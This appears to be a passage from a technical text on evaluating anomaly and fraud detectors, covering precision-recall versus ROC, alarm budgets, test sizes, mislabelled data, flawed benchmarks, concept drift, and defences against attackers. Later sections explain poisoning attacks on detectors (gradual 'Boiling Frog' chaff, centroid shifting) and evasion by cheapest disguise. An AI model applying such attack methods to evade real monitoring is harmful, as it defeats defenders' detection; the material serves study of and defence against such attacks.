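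The argument for precision-recall curves is that they make false alarms visible when normal events are very common. An increase from 100 to 1,000 false alarms a day moves a point on the service's ROC curve by less than a thousandth of the axis, but it can cut precision to about a tenth. In a real case from biology, Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. They used 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome, 111 of which were known microRNA genes. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision-recall area, 0.106. They also found that 22 of 33 earlier studies with imbalanced data had used ROC curves, while four had used precision-recall curves.

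The area under a precision-recall curve for random scores equals the base rate of the test data, so areas from datasets with different base rates are not comparable. The simulated "excellent" classifier has a precision of 97% at a detection rate of 50% when there are ten normal events for each anomaly, as in Saito and Rehmsmeier's imbalanced data. At the same threshold, its precision at the online service would be 0.7%. The developer should recalculate precision with the service's own base rate before drawing the curve.

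Joining widely spaced points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines is another mistake, because precision doesn't change linearly between them. Davis and Goadrich give an example in which the correct area under the curve is 0.031 and straight lines produce 0.50.

### The reply

Many researchers concluded that the precision-recall area is simply the better measure for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this. Suppose the developer picks a harmful session at random and sets the threshold at its score. Write *f* for the false-alarm rate at that threshold, *a* for the share of all sessions that raise an alarm, and *b* for the base rate. Averaging over all harmful sessions gives

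ROC area = 1 − average of *f*

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of *f*/*a*

The precision-recall area divides each false-alarm rate by the share of sessions flagged, so errors near the top of the ranking count for much more than errors lower down. If the highest-ranked harmful session at the service is in second place, behind a harmless one, swapping the two raises the precision-recall area by 0.025. If the lowest-ranked harmful session is in place 10,001, swapping it with a harmless session one place above raises the area by about 0.00000001. Either swap raises the ROC area by 0.00000005.

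McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which errors matter in use rather than on how rare the positive cases are. They recommend the ROC area when a miss is especially harmful, as in early cancer screening, because the cases at risk of being missed have low scores. It also suits comparisons with no particular use in mind. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when chemists can test only the most promising molecules.

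They also found that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positive cases are common. In a simulation, 5% of cases in one group and 1% in another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the precision-recall area helped mainly the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. If harmful sessions were five times as common among new accounts as among old ones, a developer who selected detectors this way might neglect the old accounts.

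McDermott and colleagues found the belief they criticise in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. Another 135 cited only sources that do not make the claim. The source cited most often argues that precision-recall curves can be more informative, but does not argue for using the area under them.

Their mathematics is convincing, but the ROC area still doesn't suit the developer's purpose. Her reviewers can read only the highest-scoring sessions, so errors near the top of the ranking matter most to her. However, both areas average over thresholds she would never use, and neither measures how many harmful sessions her reviewers would see.

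### Reporting detection at an alarm budget

A more useful figure is the detection rate at a stated number of alarms. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 alarms a day. The developer sets the threshold so that about 100 sessions a day exceed it. Without changing the threshold, she applies it to test sessions she has not used before, preferably from a later period, and counts how many of the known harmful sessions raise an alarm. The simulated classifier with an AUC of 0.98 would catch 23% of harmful sessions at this threshold, or between four and five a day.

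Choosing the threshold on the test data would make the result too favourable. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call this biased parameter selection and note that such a threshold may be hard to reproduce on real traffic. The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can also vary between sources of data, such as different collections of chats, so the developer should state which sessions she used.

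If the daily alarm budget is uncertain, the evaluator can report detection rates for several budgets, such as 20, 100 and 500 alarms. Arp and colleagues also suggest a bounded AUC, which counts only the area up to the highest false-alarm rate that people could handle. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, the simulated classifier's bounded AUC up to a false-alarm rate of 0.0018% is about 0.09.

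### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the developer tests a detector on 30 known harmful sessions and it catches them all. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)^30. That chance is 5% when *m* is 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level she can rule out only miss rates higher than that. For *n* cases without an error, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

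| Known harmful sessions, all caught | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the detector catches 27 of the 30 positive sessions, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Comparisons between detectors are just as uncertain. Suppose a second detector catches 24 of the same 30 sessions, all of which the first also caught. The two then differ on only three sessions, all in favor of the first. If two equally good detectors differed on three sessions, all three would favor the same detector a quarter of the time.

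By the same rule, she needs 3/0.000018, or roughly 170,000, harmless sessions with no false alarms to support a false-alarm rate below 0.0018%. If there is one false alarm, she needs about 264,000 sessions, and if there are two, about 350,000.

A detector must also be much better than the target to be likely to pass the test with no false alarms. If its true false-alarm rate were exactly 0.0018%, it would produce an average of three false alarms in 170,000 sessions and pass only 5% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a true rate of about one-thirteenth of the target. A larger test is fairer to a detector that only just meets the target.

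The service handles 170,000 sessions in about four hours, but these may not be enough harmless sessions for the test, because the calculation assumes that sessions are independent. If 1,000 users supply 170 sessions each, and each user behaves the same way every time, the test is about as informative as one on 1,000 independent sessions. Sessions from four hours on a Tuesday morning also don't include night-time backups or end-of-year accounting.

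Harmful sessions are even less likely to be independent. At the US supercomputing centre, a single attack caused nearly all the alerts from successful attacks. A detector that caught every alert from that attack would have shown only that it could catch one attack. The developer should therefore count separate attackers or incidents when she uses the table. The bounds apply only to kinds of attack that someone has already found.

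### Harmful sessions labelled harmless

Like the training data, the "harmless" test sessions will usually include some harmful ones that nobody noticed. Suppose the developer tests on a full day of traffic with 20 harmful sessions, of which reviewers have found ten. The detector flags nine of those ten, nine of the ten they missed, and 18 harmless sessions. Its precision is 50%, but going by the reviewers' labels, nine alarms are correct and 27 are false, so its precision appears to be 25%. Its false-alarm rate appears to be 0.0027% instead of 0.0018%.

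At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same nine sessions would be among 1,000 false alarms and would hardly change the estimate. Labelling errors matter more as the detector improves. If ten harmful sessions in each million were mislabelled as harmless, even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, and it would have only about a 19% chance of processing 170,000 supposedly harmless sessions without an apparent false alarm.

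The hidden sessions can also lead the developer to set the threshold too high and miss more attacks. This happens when she allows a fixed number of alarms on "harmless" sessions and real attacks among them use up part of that allowance.

The evaluator can correct the false-alarm rate with little work by having someone re-examine the few dozen alarms that count as false under the labels. Arp and colleagues recommend such checks, along with checks on a random sample. They also warn against removing sessions with uncertain labels from the test data, because the remaining sessions are easier to classify than those the detector will face.

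However, she should not add the newly found harmful sessions to the set she uses for the detection rate. Suppose a weaker detector catches five of the ten known harmful sessions and five of the ten hidden ones. Its detection rate on the known sessions is 50%, which matches its true rate across all 20. If reviewers then relabel the five hidden sessions it caught, its measured rate rises to ten out of 15, or 67%. The five hidden sessions it missed are still labelled harmless, so they don't count against it.

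### Ten pitfalls in security research

Published results often contain mistakes like these. Arp and colleagues listed ten pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers that applied machine learning to security, all published within the previous ten years at four leading conferences. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list to anyone designing an experiment. The table gives an example of each pitfall at the online service.

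| Pitfall | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | All test sessions come from one country |
| Label inaccuracy | Unnoticed thefts count as harmless sessions |
| Data snooping | The developer uses test sessions to choose features |
| Spurious correlations | All known attacks came from one network, and the detector learns its address |
| Biased parameter selection | The developer picks the threshold that works best on the test data |
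| Inappropriate baseline | She compares a neural network only with other neural networks |
| Inappropriate performance measures | She reports accuracy |
| Base-rate fallacy | She calls a false-alarm rate of 0.1% low and ignores the 1,000 daily alarms |
| Lab-only evaluation | She never tries the detector on live traffic |
| Inappropriate threat model | She assumes that attackers won't adapt to the detector |

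Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. More than half had unsuitable performance measures, tests confined to the laboratory, or threat models that left out attacks on the learning system itself. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. But 49 of the papers' authors answered a survey, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

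An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how much sampling bias can matter. They trained a malware detector called Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It detected 96% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it detected 85%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Google Play's web address was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

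Sampling bias is also the hardest of these problems to avoid. Biggio (2024) points out in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* that security data quickly become obsolete, so it may be impossible to obtain a large, representative collection.

### Flawed benchmarks for time series

There can be even more basic faults in tests on time series, which are measurements recorded over time, such as a server's load or a spacecraft's temperature. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular public datasets and found that a single line of standard code could solve 316 of the 367 series (86%) in Yahoo's benchmark, for example by flagging any sudden jump above a certain size. They searched for the best settings separately for each series, so the 86% doesn't show how well such code would work as a real detector. But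 problems this easy can't show whether a complicated neural network is better than a simple method.

Some of the datasets also had far too many anomalies. In several series from NASA, a single continuous anomaly filled more than half of the test data. Others had wrong labels. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical sudden drops, but only one is labeled as an anomaly, so a detector that finds both is penalized for a false alarm. Wu and Keogh also describe a "run-to-failure" bias. Recordings often stop soon after a machine breaks down, so the end of the series is a good guess for where the anomaly is.

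As a replacement, they released an archive in which each series contains exactly one anomaly, which the detector has to locate. The score is the share of series with a correct answer, which is easy to interpret. But because the detector is given that there is one anomaly, it never has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so researchers have to measure false alarms separately.

The scoring of time-series detectors can be as misleading as the data. Under a common procedure called point adjustment, a detector that flags any single moment of an anomaly gets credit for all of it, on the grounds that one alert is enough to make an operator look. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) showed that, with this adjustment, random scores can match the best published methods.

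Suppose a series of 10,000 points contains five anomalies of 100 points each, and a detector flags 2% of points at random. It flags about ten anomalous points and 190 normal ones, for an F1 score of 0.03. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one point in each anomaly. Point adjustment counts all 100 points of an anomaly as detected if any one of them is flagged, so the number of correct points rises from ten to about 434. The false alarms stay at 190, and F1 rises to 0.77.

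*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a different score when one warning per anomaly is enough. This score combines the share of anomalies detected with the precision of the individual flagged points, without adjustment. The random detector would score 0.09 on it.

Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained neural network performed about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment, so the scoring procedure was not the only problem. Researchers have since introduced several stricter scores, but *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports the adjusted score alongside others and acknowledges that it can be too high.

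*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacement scores with random detectors, which have no skill. A score failed on a series if a random detector reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With a single random attempt, no replacement score failed on more than 11% of the 250 series. With the best of 41 attempts, ROC areas failed on at least 60% of the series, but two kinds of precision-recall area failed on only 8%.

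The scarcity of anomalies explains the difference. If a test set contains one harmful session, the ROC area is the share of harmless sessions that score below it. With random scores, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the best of ten random attempts averages 0.91. The precision-recall area is one divided by the harmful session's rank. With 100,000 harmless sessions, the best precision-recall area from ten random attempts is typically around 0.0001. This gap is a better reason to prefer precision-recall areas than class imbalance alone, although researchers could also avoid inflated results by reporting every run. Lyu's real detectors were fairly simple, and random scores would have had more difficulty matching stronger ones.

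### Benchmarks for particular kinds of task

Even a benchmark with sound data and scoring may not help a developer choose a detector for her service. Röchner and colleagues argue that average rankings over many unrelated datasets hide important differences, because a method that performs poorly overall can still be the best for one kind of anomaly. They propose separate benchmarks for "scenarios", which are groups of applications with similar technical requirements. For example, patient monitoring and power-grid control both need immediate results. A search for unknown errors in a medical database can run overnight, and finding many different errors is more useful there than finding many copies of one.

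When anomalies are deliberately hidden, as in fraud and network intrusion, precision matters most because investigations are expensive. Röchner and colleagues would create a scenario only if it covered enough applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which all methods performed alike.

Their provisional categories are still too coarse for the online service. They class any anomaly rate below 1% as "very low". At an anomaly rate of 0.9%, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a precision of 89%. At the service's anomaly rate of 0.002%, which falls in the same category, the same detector has a precision of 1.8%.

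## Keeping a detector valid as behaviour changes

A test measures how well a detector worked on data from one period. Afterwards, customers adopt new software, attackers change their methods and the service may change its rules, so new data start to differ from the training data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this change in the data, called concept drift, from the resulting loss of performance, called time decay.

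### Four kinds of drift

As before, the density of all sessions at the online service is (1 − *b*)*n(x)* + *ba(x)*, where *n(x)* is the density of harmless sessions, *a(x)* that of harmful ones and *b* the base rate. Normal behaviour can change, which alters *n*. Attackers can change their methods, which alters *a*, or become more or less active, which alters *b*. The service can also redefine what counts as harmful, which moves some sessions from one group to the other. The table shows an example of each change for the detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

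| What changes | Example | Harmful sessions flagged per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 18 of 20 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Normal behaviour | A popular new backup program raises the false-alarm rate to 0.3% | 18 of 20 | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| Base rate | Attackers become twice as active | 36 of 40 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Anomalies | Half of the harmful sessions use a method that the detector doesn't recognise | 9 of 20 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
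| Definition of harm | The service bans bulk downloads, which occur in 500 otherwise ordinary sessions a day | About 18 of 520 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

The developer will notice the backup program within a day, even without labels, because false alarms triple. Detection is unchanged, but reviewers have three times as much to read.

She can hardly see the other changes in unlabelled data. When attackers become twice as active, the daily number of alarms rises from 1,018 to 1,036, but it typically varies by about 32 through chance. She would need about four weeks of data to notice the increase, and normal behaviour would have to stay the same throughout. A new method of attack is just as hard to see, because harmful sessions make up 0.002% of the total and even a complete change in *a(x)* barely alters the sum. The ban on bulk downloads doesn't alter the sum at all, so she has to learn about it from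 whoever wrote it.

Labels from reviewed alarms help reveal a change in the base rate, since the number of confirmed cases doubles when attacks double. But if confirmed cases fall from 18 a day to nine, attackers may be half as active, or half of them may have switched to a method that the detector misses. The reviewed alarms could look exactly the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from sessions that raised no alarm.

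When false alarms triple, the quickest fix is to raise the threshold until they fall back to their old number, but this turns some correct alarms into misses. The simulated detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches 46% of harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the scores of all harmless sessions rise just enough to triple the false alarms, raising the threshold to restore the 0.1% rate lowers detection to 33%.

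### Testing in time order

Researchers often overlook time decay because they divide their data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Malicious programs come in families of similar variants, so a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data, whereas a detector in use has no examples of the families that will appear next year.

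Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malware, in line with estimates for Android apps in general. They tested Drebin, the malware detector that Arp and colleagues also examined, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's built-in functions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training and test data | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
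|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Testing in time order cuts Drebin's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half when the share of malware is realistic, but barely lowers either score when 90% of the apps are malware. At that ratio, a program that flagged every app would have a precision of 90%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 score of 0.95, so a high score doesn't show that a detector can tell malware from safe apps. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 score of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware.

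Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. Every training example must be older than every test example. Harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier may learn which Android functions existed when an app was written. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

They also propose a summary score, the area under time (AUT). If *f*₁ to *f*_N are a detector's monthly scores,

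AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + … + (*f*_N−1 + *f*_N)/2] / (*N* − 1)

This is close to a plain average. Over the 24 test months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep neural network that used Drebin's features. The original papers would have made MaMaDroid look best. But the average can hide a decline. A detector that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 gets the same 0.6 as one that stays at 0.6. Drebin's monthly scores were higher than the neural network's for the first few months, so it might be the better choice for a developer who retrains often.

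Most of the errors were misses. Over the two years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised 965 false alarms, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and raised 274. An operator who checked only the alarms would have seen little wrong with either detector.

The experiment covers one kind of malware, and Pendlebury and colleagues say that other fields need their own tests. They also left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, which are probably among the hardest to classify. The share of malware they treat as realistic is still 5,000 times the base rate at the online service.

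### Late and selective labels in payment fraud

A developer needs recent labels to update a classifier, but card companies' labels are late and incomplete. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe three difficulties that occur together: customers' habits and fraudsters' strategies change, genuine payments far outnumber frauds, and investigators can check only a small set of payments promptly. The researchers worked with an industrial partner and ran experiments on more than 75 million card transactions from a three-year period.

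The first labels come from investigators, who examine payments that the detector has flagged. Labels for nearly all other payments come several days later, when customers have had time to report any they didn't authorise. Until then, an unreported fraud looks like a genuine payment. Suppose customers report half the undetected frauds within a week. If the company retrains its model on the past week's payments and treats every unreported one as genuine, at least half of the undetected frauds in the training data have the wrong label. Waiting a month would give better labels, but the training data would then have no examples of fraud methods that first appeared during that month.

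In an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues compared ways of using the two kinds of label. They got the best results by training one classifier on the investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then combining their outputs, and they concluded that the two kinds need separate handling. One likely reason is that the investigators' few verdicts contain the newest information about fraud but would have little influence among millions of older labels. The verdicts also cover only payments that already looked suspicious, so a classifier trained on them alone would misrepresent ordinary spending.

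Retraining on these verdicts creates the same feedback loop as at the online service, because investigators never see a method of fraud that the detector scores as safe. Card companies can break the loop because customers read their statements and complain. The online service may not have this help, because customers may never find out that an intruder has copied their data.

The general remedy is to investigate some events that the detector did not select. Attacks are so rare on the service that sampling uniformly from all sessions takes too much work, but the developer can sample some groups more heavily than others. Suppose a new kind of attack produces ten sessions a day, all of which score among the 10,000 sessions just below the threshold. If a reviewer examines 50 of these at random each day, which takes a full working day at ten minutes each, he will find an attack about every 20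 days. If he drew the 50 from the whole service, he would find one about every 2,000 days.

The reviewer examined one in 200 sessions from that group, so each harmful session he finds counts as 200. The developer can use this weighting to estimate how many harmful sessions the detector misses. But the estimate is complete only if every session has some chance of selection, so she must also sample a few sessions with very low scores. If the new attack scores lower than most harmless sessions, the reviewer will probably not find it in any reasonable time.

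### Choosing when and how to update

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, but the developer then has to decide how far back the training data should go. A model trained on the past 30 days soon treats the new backup program as normal, but its data doesn't cover the accountants closing their books once a year. Two years of data would include the accountants' work, but for months after the backup program is introduced, most of the examples would predate it.

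She could instead retrain only when a drift test finds that recent sessions differ from older ones. The test might be as simple as counting the detector's alarms or as elaborate as SPARKER's comparison of two datasets. Retraining this way saves work when behaviour is stable and catches abrupt changes between scheduled updates. But drift tests also raise false alarms. If she tests 50 independent features every day and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, she will get at least one false drift alarm on about 40% of days. Drift tests also rarely detect new methods of attack, because these involve too few sessions to change the overall distribution much.

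A third policy is to set aside cases the classifier has low confidence in and leave them for people to decide. In a fourth, active learning, analysts label the cases the classifier is least certain about, and the developer adds them to the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues compared these two policies with monthly retraining on everything. The scores are AUT for F1 over 24 months, with 10% malware in the original training data.

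| Policy | Apps labelled | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Set aside uncertain apps | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% each month | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the most uncertain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

With about 30 well-chosen labels a month, Drebin improved more than half as much as it did with 3,000. Labelling every app would have meant about 100 a day, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80.

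Setting apps aside was less reliable. For Drebin, people would have had to examine 10,283 apps, far more than the 709 labels that gave nearly the same score. MaMaDroid set aside 3,595 apps and did slightly worse than with no update. This may be because it misclassified many apps with high confidence, and a rule based on low confidence would not select those. Active learning has the same weakness. If the model classifies slow theft as harmless with high confidence, an analyst will never be asked to label it.

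Pendlebury and colleagues also tried training MaMaDroid on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. This raised its score without updates from 0.32 to 0.53 and required no extra labelling, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

Even with everything labelled, neither detector regained its score on the random split. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the paper, warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. Results in practice would probably be worse than those in the table. Pendlebury and colleagues used labels from antivirus programs after the verdicts had settled, which takes about a year. A developer who retrained each month would have had only provisional verdicts.

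### How updating lets an attacker change the detector

Under all of these policies except setting cases aside, recent events influence the next version of the detector. An attacker can produce some of those events. Poisoning means influencing the training data so that the detector later accepts a harmful event. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker disguises the event without changing the detector.

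Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much poisoning a very simple detector can withstand. The detector keeps a centre *c*, the average of past normal events, and flags any event whose distance from *c* is greater than a fixed radius *r*. Whenever it accepts an event *x*, it moves the centre slightly towards it:

*c*_new = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

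Here *n* is the length of the detector's memory, in events. Flagged events don't move the centre, so the attacker has to send events that the detector accepts. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best choice is an event exactly *r* from the centre, in the direction of his intended attack. Each such event moves the centre by *r*/*n*. With a memory of 1,000 events, that is a thousandth of the radius, so moving the centre by two radii takes 2,000 events, none of which raises an alarm.

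A detector that never forgets is harder to move. Each new event then has less weight than the one before, because it joins an ever larger average. After *i* attack events, the centre has moved by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii, where *n* is the number of events in the original training data. To move it by *D* radii, the attacker therefore needs at least

*i* = *n*(*e*^*D* − 1)

With *n* = 1,000, moving the centre of a detector with unlimited memory by two radii takes about 6,400 events, and moving it by five takes about 147,000, compared with 2,000 and 5,000 for the detector that forgets. But the detector is updated so that it can follow legitimate changes, and unlimited memory slows that just as much.

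Real attacks may require a shift of less than one radius. Kloft and Laskov recorded web requests at a German research institute for ten days and compared them with 20 known exploits, inputs that take advantage of a flaw in a program. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary of normal requests. In one experiment, the detector stored 250 requests and, whenever it accepted a new one, replaced the most similar stored request. An attacker who controlled all incoming requests could get an exploit accepted after replacing 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or about 5 to 88.

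### Limiting the attacker's share

An attacker seldom controls all the traffic, and legitimate events pull the centre back. Suppose he supplies a share ν of the events, and the centre has moved *D* radii from where it started. An attack event pushes it 1/*n* radii further, and a legitimate event pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when

ν = (1 − ν)*D*, or *D* = ν/(1 − ν)

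On average, the centre never moves further than this, however long the attacker continues. If he controls 5% of the traffic, he can move it by only 0.053 radii. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the nearest of the 20 exploits would require 5.5% of the traffic and the furthest 15.2%. When they simulated an attack with the furthest exploit, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

The limit depends on whose traffic the detector averages. If the online service kept one centre for all sessions, 5.5% would be about 55,000 sessions a day. If the developer kept a separate centre for the old file-transfer program, which accounts for 500 sessions a day, 28 would be enough. If she kept one for each user, as in Denning's profiles, unusual behaviour would be easier to spot, but a dishonest user would supply all the data for his own profile, so the limit would no longer protect it from poisoning.

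For a detector shared by all users, the developer can limit how much data each account contributes. If she trained on one session per user per day, an attacker would need more than 11,000 of the service's 200,000 accounts to supply 5.5% of the training data.

The calculation of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate event. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts to flag some legitimate events, which then no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend that operators stop updating the detector when the false-alarm rate passes a set limit. In their data, a limit of 0.5% was high enough not to interfere with normal operation. With that limit, an attacker with 5% of the traffic could move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, to estimate the false-alarm rate before the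 data affect the detector.

This defence conflicts with the main reason for updating the detector. When the new backup program triples the false alarms at the online service, a drift alarm would prompt the developer to retrain, but a poisoning safeguard set at, say, 0.2% would prompt her to stop. The false-alarm rate alone can't show which response is right, so somebody has to find out why it rose.

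Kloft and Laskov's exact formulas apply to one simple detector and an attacker who knows its precise state. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates how many poisoned examples are needed to defeat three other methods: the one-class support vector machine; LOF, which compares local densities; and DBSCAN, which groups events into dense clusters.

### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

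Retraining from scratch does not prevent poisoning either. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for Abilene, a network that linked American research institutions. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which traffic on the network's links varies most. It treats the first four directions as normal variation and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them. Its operators retrain it every week, after removing the anomalies it found.

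The attacker in the study plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. During the training week, he adds traffic, called "chaff", to that route. This increases the variation there, so PCA learns to treat large changes on the route as normal. Adding chaff when traffic is already heavy works better than adding it at random, because it increases the variation more.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier summary of the work, that the detector normally missed 4% of floods. It missed 24% when chaff raised the average traffic on the route's links by 10%. An attacker who could see and add to traffic everywhere in the network, and who knew future traffic levels, could raise the miss rate to 38% with the same 10% increase, though Rubinstein and colleagues consider such an attacker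 unrealistic.

A sudden 10% increase in traffic might attract attention, so a patient attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more in each later one. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "Boiling Frog" attack. Each week's detector accepts most of the chaff because the previous week's chaff has widened the range of variation it treats as normal. With traffic growing by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

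As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance in PCA with a measure that extreme values affect less, the median absolute deviation (MAD). For measurements *r*₁ to *r*_n, it is

MAD = 1.486 × median of |*r*_i − median of all *r*|

The factor 1.486 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. For example, the traffic measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a MAD of 1.5. If an attacker raises the last one to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40 but the MAD stays at 1.5. Rubinstein and colleagues used the MAD to choose the directions of normal variation and set the alarm threshold from medians instead of means. In their tests, poisoning had little effect on the new detector, and without poisoning it performed about as well as the original.

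The evidence is weaker for gradual poisoning than for attacks lasting a single week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene traffic, but it changed so much that the original detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. They therefore tested the Boiling Frog attack on simulated traffic whose underlying pattern stayed the same every week. They chose this as an easy case for the original detector, so its failure is strong evidence against that detector. The results are weaker evidence about the defence, because with real traffic a detector also has to tell poisoning from harmless drift, which they acknowledge is difficult.

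Methods based on medians also resist legitimate change that affects only a minority of the data. If a new backup program caused heavy traffic during a tenth of the week's measurements, those measurements would have as little effect on the MAD as an attacker's chaff. The detector could then keep flagging the backups after every weekly retraining until someone confirmed they were harmless and adjusted the detector by hand.

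## Testing against an adversary who knows the detector

When a new backup program tripled the false alarms at the online service, retraining the detector solved the problem, because backup software doesn't react to detectors. But a thief who loses a stolen account to an alarm changes whatever he thinks gave him away, so his next sessions depend on how the detector works. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that methods for following drift account for changes in the data over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

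The developer measured her 90% detection rate on sessions by people who had not tried to avoid this detector, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector will catch people who do. Testing on newer sessions doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can adapt to each new version of the detector. She also needs to test it against people who know how it works and are trying to evade it.

### The price of a disguise

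Dalvi and colleagues treat evasion as a game between a defender and an adversary. The defender builds a classifier and incurs a penalty for each feature it measures and each error it makes. The adversary can change the features of a harmful event until the classifier accepts it, but he incurs a penalty for each change. He disguises the event only if the smallest total penalty for getting it accepted is less than his gain from acceptance. A spammer, for example, won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells his product.

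They worked out the adversary's best move against naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up points for each feature and flags an event if the total exceeds a threshold. The best move is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. The table gives invented prices for the changes available to a thief whose session is 4 points over.

| Change | Points removed | Cost to the thief |
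|---|---|---|
| Work at the account owner's usual hours | 1.5 | $20 |
| Use the same program as the owner | 2.0 | $50 |
| Connect from the owner's usual network | 2.5 | $100 |
| Copy a tenth as much data per session | 3.0 | $400 |

His cheapest disguise is to act during the owner's usual hours and use the owner's network, which costs him $120. With many features, finding the cheapest disguise can take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues give a method that gets as close to the minimum cost as the adversary likes.

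The defender can more easily calculate a lower limit on the price. The change of hours costs the least per point in the table, removing 1.5 points for $20. Removing all 4 points would therefore cost the thief at least $53, so a thief who stands to gain less than that has no financial reason to use a disguise.

The defender can then build a second classifier that expects the disguise. In experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, this classifier could filter spam far better than an ordinary one. But they assumed that both players know each other's costs, and that the adversary thinks the defender is unaware of him. In reality, he would notice the new classifier and change his disguise again. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton describe this continuing game, with each side adjusting to the other in turn, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simple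 version of the game has a stable outcome, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, but computing one is usually infeasible.

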